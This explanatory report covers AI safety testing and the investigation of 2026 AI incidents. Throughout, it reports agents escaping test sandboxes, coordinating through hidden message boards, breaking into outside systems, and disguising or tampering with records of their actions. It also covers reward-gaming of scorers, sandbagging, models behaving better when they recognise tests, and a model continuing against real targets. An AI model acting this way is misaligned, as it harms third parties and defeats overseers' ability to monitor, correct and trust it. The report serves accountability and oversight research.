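Testers try to find out the most a model can do. They test its safeguards by requesting something harmful and seeing how hard it is to get. They also check whether the model tends to do harmful things nobody asked for, such as deceiving its operators or exceeding its instructions.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). But it never refused in up to 300 turns on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards apparently depended more on how a request was worded than on how dangerous the work was.

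CAISI also measured how detailed the answers were and found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail, which means a model that complies with a request may still give little help. In biology, the center scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so those results can't show whether the answers would have been useful.

Tendencies are the hardest to test, because testers have to give the model an opportunity to misbehave without suggesting that it should. Sometimes a tendency turns up in a test of something else. In 2026 AISI tested the hacking skill of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by giving it a capture-the-flag task and access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

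Models also cheat on tests. During another cyber evaluation, which the testers had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The AI Security Institute treats its counts of such attempts as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some. Cheating can also make a test of ability misleading, because a model that finds the answer elsewhere appears to have a skill it may lack.

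### What the institutes have found

*Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) is AISI's broadest public account of its testing and covers two years. On cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience, the best models' success rate rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%. In a biology study, novices with an AI model were nearly five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as novices who had only the internet, though carrying out such a plan in a laboratory is harder than writing it.

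The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time this took rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. This is progress, though seven hours would not stop a determined attacker, who could also share the method afterwards.

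Those figures are already out of date. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The gap between them matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can monitor a closed model's users and withdraw the model if necessary, but can do neither once people have downloaded an open model's parameters.

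The testers used 70 short tasks in four levels of difficulty. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The two models also did about equally well on the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, so the lower token limit had probably not distorted the comparison.

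The testers also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. From these results, the testers put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. They considered the network result weaker evidence because they had few such networks. They had also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

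CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. These are some of its scores, in percent:

| Test | Problems public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture the flag) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
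| PortBench (translating software) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Z.ai had described its model, GLM-5.2, as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, a private test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench. One possible reason for the wider gap is that public problems end up in training data, so a model may have already seen them. PortBench may also be harder, which would leave more room for differences between strong and weak models to show. In either case, a government laboratory that writes its own problems can check a company's claims in a way that customers cannot.

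CAISI and AISI used different problems, but both placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. This agreement makes the result more credible, although the two groups are not fully independent, since CAISI ran some tests with AISI's software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests they ran together on another Chinese model after its launch on July 16, while its developer was still preparing to release the parameters by July 27.

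GLM-5.3 followed within months, and CAISI published an assessment of it on September 17. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison would be more convincing from a public institute. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. This is close to AISI's range, and it is too early to say that the gap is still narrowing.

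AISI's newest findings concern whether people can oversee models in use. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the model properties that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read.

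A monitor and the model it watches may also fail for a shared reason, as a reactor's pumps can. If the model attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor independently misses 1 attempt in 100, an attempt goes undetected once in 100,000 tasks. But if both learned from similar data, the attempts the model makes may be exactly the ones the monitor misses.

### METR's review of Anthropic

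METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a comparison from outside government. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long argument that catastrophic harm from its models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own, so their work is more like the Lewis review of the reactor study than like CAISI's evaluations. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

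The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Nobody has to prove that a weak model will behave well, since it could do little damage if it did not. Nuclear engineers relied on a similar argument before they began to doubt that containment buildings would hold. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely on evidence about how they tend to behave, which tests measure least reliably.

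METR had much more access to internal data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Both reviews also cover a period that pre-release tests can miss, when developers use new models for their own work before customers get them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that some risks now appear during development. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of these risks, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

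### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose that testers run a model $n$ times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, and a model with that rate would fail 10,000 times in a day of a million tasks. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. By the same calculation, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown showed only that the rate was probably below one in 100 per reactor-year.

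Small tests can miss even common failures. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of AISI's runs. If the runs were independent and that was the true rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of never seeing this happen.

If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So an institute that sees no successful jailbreak in 300 trials cannot rule out a weakness that an attacker would very probably exploit within 300 attempts.

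The trials are seldom fully independent either. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks make 350 attempts, but a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. With $m$ attempts per task and a correlation of $r$ between attempts at the same task, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, those 350 attempts give about as much information as 117 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.9% to 2.6%. Adding new tasks lowers the bound much more than adding attempts at the same tasks.

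### Tests that differ from use

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the model will be used after release. If they do not, more trials only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in the trials, not of how it will behave in use.

CAISI tested AI models for agent hijacking, in which an agent follows hidden instructions in something it reads, such as an email. It took 31 published attacks, picked the most effective one against each model, and planted it in emails, calendar entries and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2, but a real attacker would not be limited to a fixed list. CAISI then had an automated system search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer under this search than other open models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

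Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes an attack there might fail against a well-protected company.

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. AISI had given models internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the runs that affected outsiders, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access and the live monitoring that the institute introduced before resuming most of its work. These changes were sensible, but a model tested with restricted access may show less of what it could do for an attacker without those limits.

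A harder problem arises if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better when it can. Suppose it recognizes a fraction $q$ of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the others carry any information, so the upper bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}$$

If a model passes 300 trials but recognizes 90% of them as tests, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, where its failure rate could be 10%. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers do not know what share of tests a model recognizes, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

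A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported an exercise that tested whether sandbagging could be detected. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Training a sandbagging model on even one correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance. But the same training also improved the models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

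### Results without causes

Bache's group could burst a boiler, change one condition, and burst another. Bache's explanation of why fusible plates failed led directly to a remedy. An AI evaluation seldom explains a failure well enough to do that. AISI recorded that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the simulated attack and then stalled. Its testers could not say whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. A developer would remove these two limitations in different ways.

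Good results are also hard to interpret when their cause is unknown. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI examined other models and found that newer ones behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models being more aware of being tested. Either would explain the test results, but only improved training would be a reason to expect good behavior outside the test.

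Some researchers reply that the causes can be found, and training experiments already support this view. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. About 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were then malicious. The effect disappeared when the examples instead showed a user asking for insecure code to teach a security class. The code was just as flawed in both versions, so the flaws alone were not the cause, and the apparent intention behind them mattered. Much as Bache did, the researchers produced the failure themselves and changed one condition.

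Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, can sometimes change a test condition without retraining the model. For the *System Card* of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic's staff suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This is evidence that the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. The experiment can't show how much that recognition contributed, because the researchers may have suppressed only some of the relevant activity or disturbed other activity too.

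By late 2026 these methods could establish what caused particular behaviors in particular models, but nobody could use them to explain a frontier model's behavior in general. Such experiments are also difficult for outside testers, who need to retrain a model or see inside it, and a developer may let them do neither. Anthropic could do both. Drawing on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", it concluded in its August risk report only that severe, pervasive misalignment it had not detected was "somewhat unlikely". AISI judged in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that no other method could yet fully replace reading the reasoning that models write out, even though that reasoning was becoming less informative.

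## Investigations of AI incidents

In 2026 some evaluations caused the kind of harm they were meant to prevent. AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out multi-step tasks, escaped the environments developers had built to contain them and broke into other organizations' computers. As far as anyone knows, nobody died, and the agents took mostly login details and limited amounts of private data. Investigators now had real failures to study, as accident boards do, but in most cases the developer decided who could investigate and what they could see.

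### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model without the safeguards it uses in its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents meant to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. They got around the controls on internet access and entered Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not notice for a week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging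 Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were behind the breach.

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each investigated the breach. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own server records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These records were valuable because OpenAI did not control them. OpenAI investigated its own side, with the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers, and invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved.

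METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

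OpenAI also chose the period the researchers could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The outside researchers at METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Press reports had described the agents as trying to steal the answers to a test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack, within hours of finding each other. They believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up that check. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

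Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Many of the agents also had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that a task can't be done, might therefore prevent more trouble than hiding the answers better.

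Outsiders learned much less about what OpenAI's staff had done. OpenAI's technical report says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal system until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs that the company missed.

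An accident board would want to ask the people on call what they could see on June 27 and whether anyone was under pressure to finish the tests. METR's questions were about the agents, and its remit did not include checking OpenAI's report. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's own account of its decisions. Forlini points out that this account leaves out the instructions the researchers gave the agents.

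More incidents came out gradually. At the end of July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents had also accessed four other services. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after journalists exposed one case, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

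### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems at three organizations. The earliest run was from April. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

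Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left a connection open. The models therefore had not escaped in the way OpenAI's had. When they found real computers, they mostly treated these as part of the exercise.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is plausible because the models had false information, but it is also the more convenient conclusion for a company that sells the models. The evidence is mixed. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, noted that its plan would be unacceptable if it was, and persuaded itself that everything was simulated. A newer research model recognized that its target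 was real and stopped.

Anthropic and Irregular investigated together, so the organizations whose misunderstanding had caused the problem were also explaining it. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. It was also arranging for METR to review all the transcripts and run some of the models. This would let outsiders check Anthropic's interpretation, although the company was not obliged to allow it.

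A government institute might not be neutral either. Mythos 5 had also affected outsiders during the AI Security Institute's own tests. Any inquiry into that incident has to consider how the institute set up the test, which is a reason for someone outside the institute to conduct it.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which handles the country's public health insurance payments. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament at a senator's request.

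OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of past tests and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on September 24 and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI later apologized and set up an Australian task force.

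| Incident (2026) | Break-in | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |

Services Australia could examine its own servers and confirmed the weakness the agent had used. OpenAI had the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The early assurance that the agent had not seen patients' records came from OpenAI's own review.

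The Australian government ordered a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department (PM&C). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia among the other participants. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* has about two pages on what happened. Most of the rest covers the government's own preparations, such as how agencies share information and what companies should have to report, and does not explain why the agent broke in. Services Australia was also helping to review a case in which it had itself missed an important email, much as the Commerce Department once investigated crashes that its own radio beams might have caused.

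### A duty to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents to the state within 72 hours.

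These laws may not cover most of what happened in 2026. California's definition includes

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behavior.

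Only the last part of the definition could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack. Some of the agents tampered with the records of their own actions, in a test designed to measure hacking, not deceit. A lawyer could still argue that this tampering did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach fits the definition less well, since one agent took data from a statistics portal.

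The laws would have made a difference if they had applied to the Medicare breach. OpenAI told Services Australia at least 29 days after learning of the breach, roughly twice as long as California allows and almost ten times as long as New York will. But the laws would have required the company to tell state officials in the United States, and neither deadline requires a developer to tell the victim.

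The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident. The Hugging Face attack went unrecognized at OpenAI for a week, the Medicare breach for up to 54 days, and Anthropic's earliest case for about three months. A shorter deadline would not have reduced these delays, and could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search old records. A law requiring developers to keep such records and check them regularly might uncover more incidents than shortening the deadline from 15 days to three.

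In October 2026 the UK government announced a plan to examine the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses could be very valuable. At OpenAI, the alert of June 27 and the system failure of July 4 were both warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. If other developers had heard about them at the time, they could have checked their own test environments. American pilots began to report near misses in large numbers after the government offered them some protection from punishment, and AI companies may need a similar incentive to report frankly.

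An Australian review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation created no rule and set no start date. AAP's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator. The regulator could eventually enforce a reporting requirement.

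A company with a duty to report an incident still chooses the words, and it can describe only what it has noticed. An investigator with legal powers can choose the questions, demand records and interview the staff who were on call. METR had to rely on an invitation. Its researchers stood by their conclusions, but they acknowledged in a footnote that they had been conscious, while writing, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. An investigator with a right of access would not have that concern, because access would not depend on an invitation.

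### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had already tried a public board for investigating digital failures. In May 2021, after Russian hackers entered government networks through SolarWinds software, President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. It began work in early 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. A senior department official chaired the board, and a Google executive was deputy chair.

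The board published three reviews. The first, in 2022, concerned a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of products relied on. The second, in 2023, examined a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with simple methods. The third, in 2024, covered Chinese hackers who read the email of senior American officials by forging credentials for Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that this intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

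The Microsoft review is the best evidence that such a board can be useful. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained the digital key they used. The board kept asking about it, and in March 2024 the company corrected its statement, acknowledging that it had found no direct evidence for that explanation. Without the board's questions, other companies might have kept guarding against an unproven cause.

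The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Its members had other full-time jobs. Critics objected that technology executives were judging their own companies' competitors, customers or suppliers. Members with a conflict could step aside, as the Google executive did in the Microsoft review, but the board then lost some of its expertise. The board never produced a review of the SolarWinds attack, which Biden's order had made its first task.

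In January 2025, at the start of Donald Trump's second term, the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks, and it never published a report on the case. The board was easy to end because it existed by presidential order. A board created by Congress would probably be harder to remove, though Roosevelt abolished one, the Air Safety Board, in 1940.

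### Bills in Congress

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Derek Johnson, September 24, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Ed Markey that would correct several of these weaknesses. The president would appoint five members to a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers and forensic experts and could subpoena witnesses. It would study near misses as well as successful attacks, and would not assign legal fault.

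However, the board's remit may be too narrow. Johnson reports that it would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The Australian portal is not an American federal system, and whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure is debatable. The board could perhaps investigate such cases through its power to study near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, but a company that did not want an investigation would have grounds to object.

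Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also create a board inside NIST. The board would develop evaluations and best practices rather than investigate incidents, and some of its members would come from AI developers. NIST would separately run a public database of incidents, to which companies and researchers could report voluntarily, and would identify causal factors for each case.

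Warner's bill gives NIST no power to subpoena evidence about an incident and does not require companies to preserve any. NIST would have to infer causes from voluntary submissions and public reports. It would also have to anonymize the affected people and organizations unless they agreed to be named, and consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. These protections might encourage more reports, which would help researchers look for patterns. But nobody could use the resulting database to settle a dispute about what happened at a particular company.

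| Body | Who chooses its members | Can it compel evidence? | Does it investigate incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | Homeland Security officials | No | Yes |
| Markey's proposed board | President, with Senate confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| Warner's proposed AI risk board | Federal agencies, mainly the Commerce Department | No | No |

In November, members of both parties proposed another board, which would review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Combining the two makes sense because investigators may not know at first which kind of incident they are investigating. For four days after announcing its breach, Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but not whether a criminal, a foreign government or a careless company was responsible.

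The AI Kill Switch Act, also proposed in 2026, is named for a different problem, stopping a dangerous system. Stopping a system is more urgent than explaining what it did, but how a company stops it affects what investigators can learn. Deleting a model and its records may destroy the equivalent of the wreckage in an accident investigation. OpenAI instead quarantined the parameters of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which preserved the main piece of evidence, although no law required this. A subpoena is useful only for records that still exist, so a duty to preserve them has to apply from the moment a company suspects an incident, before any board has decided to investigate.

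### Macrae's proposal and the objections

In 2021, Carl Macrae, who studies how organizations manage safety, argued for investigating AI incidents the way air crashes are investigated. His essay's title contrasts the detectives in the film *Blade Runner*, who hunt down and destroy dangerous androids, with "tin kickers", a nickname for air crash investigators. He argues that removing a faulty machine teaches little. He wants independent investigators to examine the whole system around it, including the people who designed, tested and used it, and to share what they learn with everyone who could make the same mistake.

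The 2026 incidents support his argument. In the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and two of Anthropic's three cases, an agent could not complete its task in the expected way and looked for another target. The developers also learned late what their agents had done. These similarities between separate accounts may be partly a coincidence. A permanent board could check whether they are by comparing the original records, which no single developer can do for its competitors' tests.

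Companies can object that investigators would expose trade secrets, but the METR investigation suggests that the risk comes mainly from publication. OpenAI gave the researchers over a thousand unredacted transcripts and then restricted what they could quote. A public board could work similarly, but the board rather than the company should decide what the public needs to see. The Decoder reports that METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Developers will probably resist this more, since training data is among the things they most want to keep from competitors.

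Investigators do not need to reproduce an AI incident exactly, which matters because a model may behave differently each time it runs. The Comet investigators never repeated the Elba crash but showed, with another aircraft, that the cabin could fail. A preserved AI model is an even better substitute than a second aircraft because every copy is identical. Rare failures are still hard to reproduce. Anthropic found 6 break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If investigators repeated the same mixture of tests under the same conditions, they would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. They could avoid most of that work by repeating only the scenarios that went wrong, with a simulated internet in place of the real one.

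Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may have altered the evidence of what it did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised, always on a small scale. The volume of material also forced the researchers to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. To guard against tampering, investigators would need records that the model can't reach, such as logs from the computers it connected to. Hugging Face's server records were useful partly for this reason.

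Models also change quickly. The NTSB took a year to explain the collision over the Potomac, and in that time a developer may replace its best model several times. A finding about one model's behavior might be out of date before a board published it. Findings about an organization should last longer, because a new model will not fix problems such as staff misjudging an alert, nobody checking a connection, or a warning going to the wrong inbox. Useful reports do not have to take a year, since OpenAI and METR published within seven weeks of the attack.

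Deciding what counts as an accident may be the hardest problem. In aviation, a death, a serious injury or major damage to an aircraft usually qualifies. But an AI agent can do something alarming without harming anyone, or cause harm while following its instructions. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Warner's bill is much broader and includes any event that "materially increases" the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment, with NIST to explain those words in non-binding guidance. A narrow definition would miss most of the 2026 cases, while a broad one could produce more reports than a small board can handle.

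A board could begin with cases in which an agent enters an outside organization's systems without permission. Investigators can usually establish this from the victim's records without first deciding what the model intended or whether its developer was at fault. This criterion would cover the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three cases and the Medicare breach, but not OpenAI's June alert, which people could report as a near miss.

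## Whether AI institutes can shape rules before a major accident

Even a well-designed investigation board would start work only after an agent had broken into something. AI safety institutes test many models before release, so they could give legislators evidence earlier. The usefulness of that evidence depends on which models and records the institutes can access and how much they publish.

### What each institute can demand

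The British institute depends on the goodwill of developers. It also depends on the goodwill of the White House, as its 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026 showed. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this in the House of Commons.

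The campaign group ControlAI says the government had promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. That would make the institute harder to close, but Parliament would have to decide separately whether to let it demand models.

The AI Security Institute also decides what to publish, and says its work is too sensitive to disclose the full scope of its methods and research objectives. Members of Parliament can also find it hard to reach. In September 2026 a committee studying AI and the workforce complained, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date during a recess.

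In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a classified process for assessing models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security officials design secret tests of hacking ability. A model that meets a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, sets the threshold and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it.

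On August 3 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but the White House has become more involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials around April to help manage the center, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write the center into law, which might give it some of the permanence that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. A House panel advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security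 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

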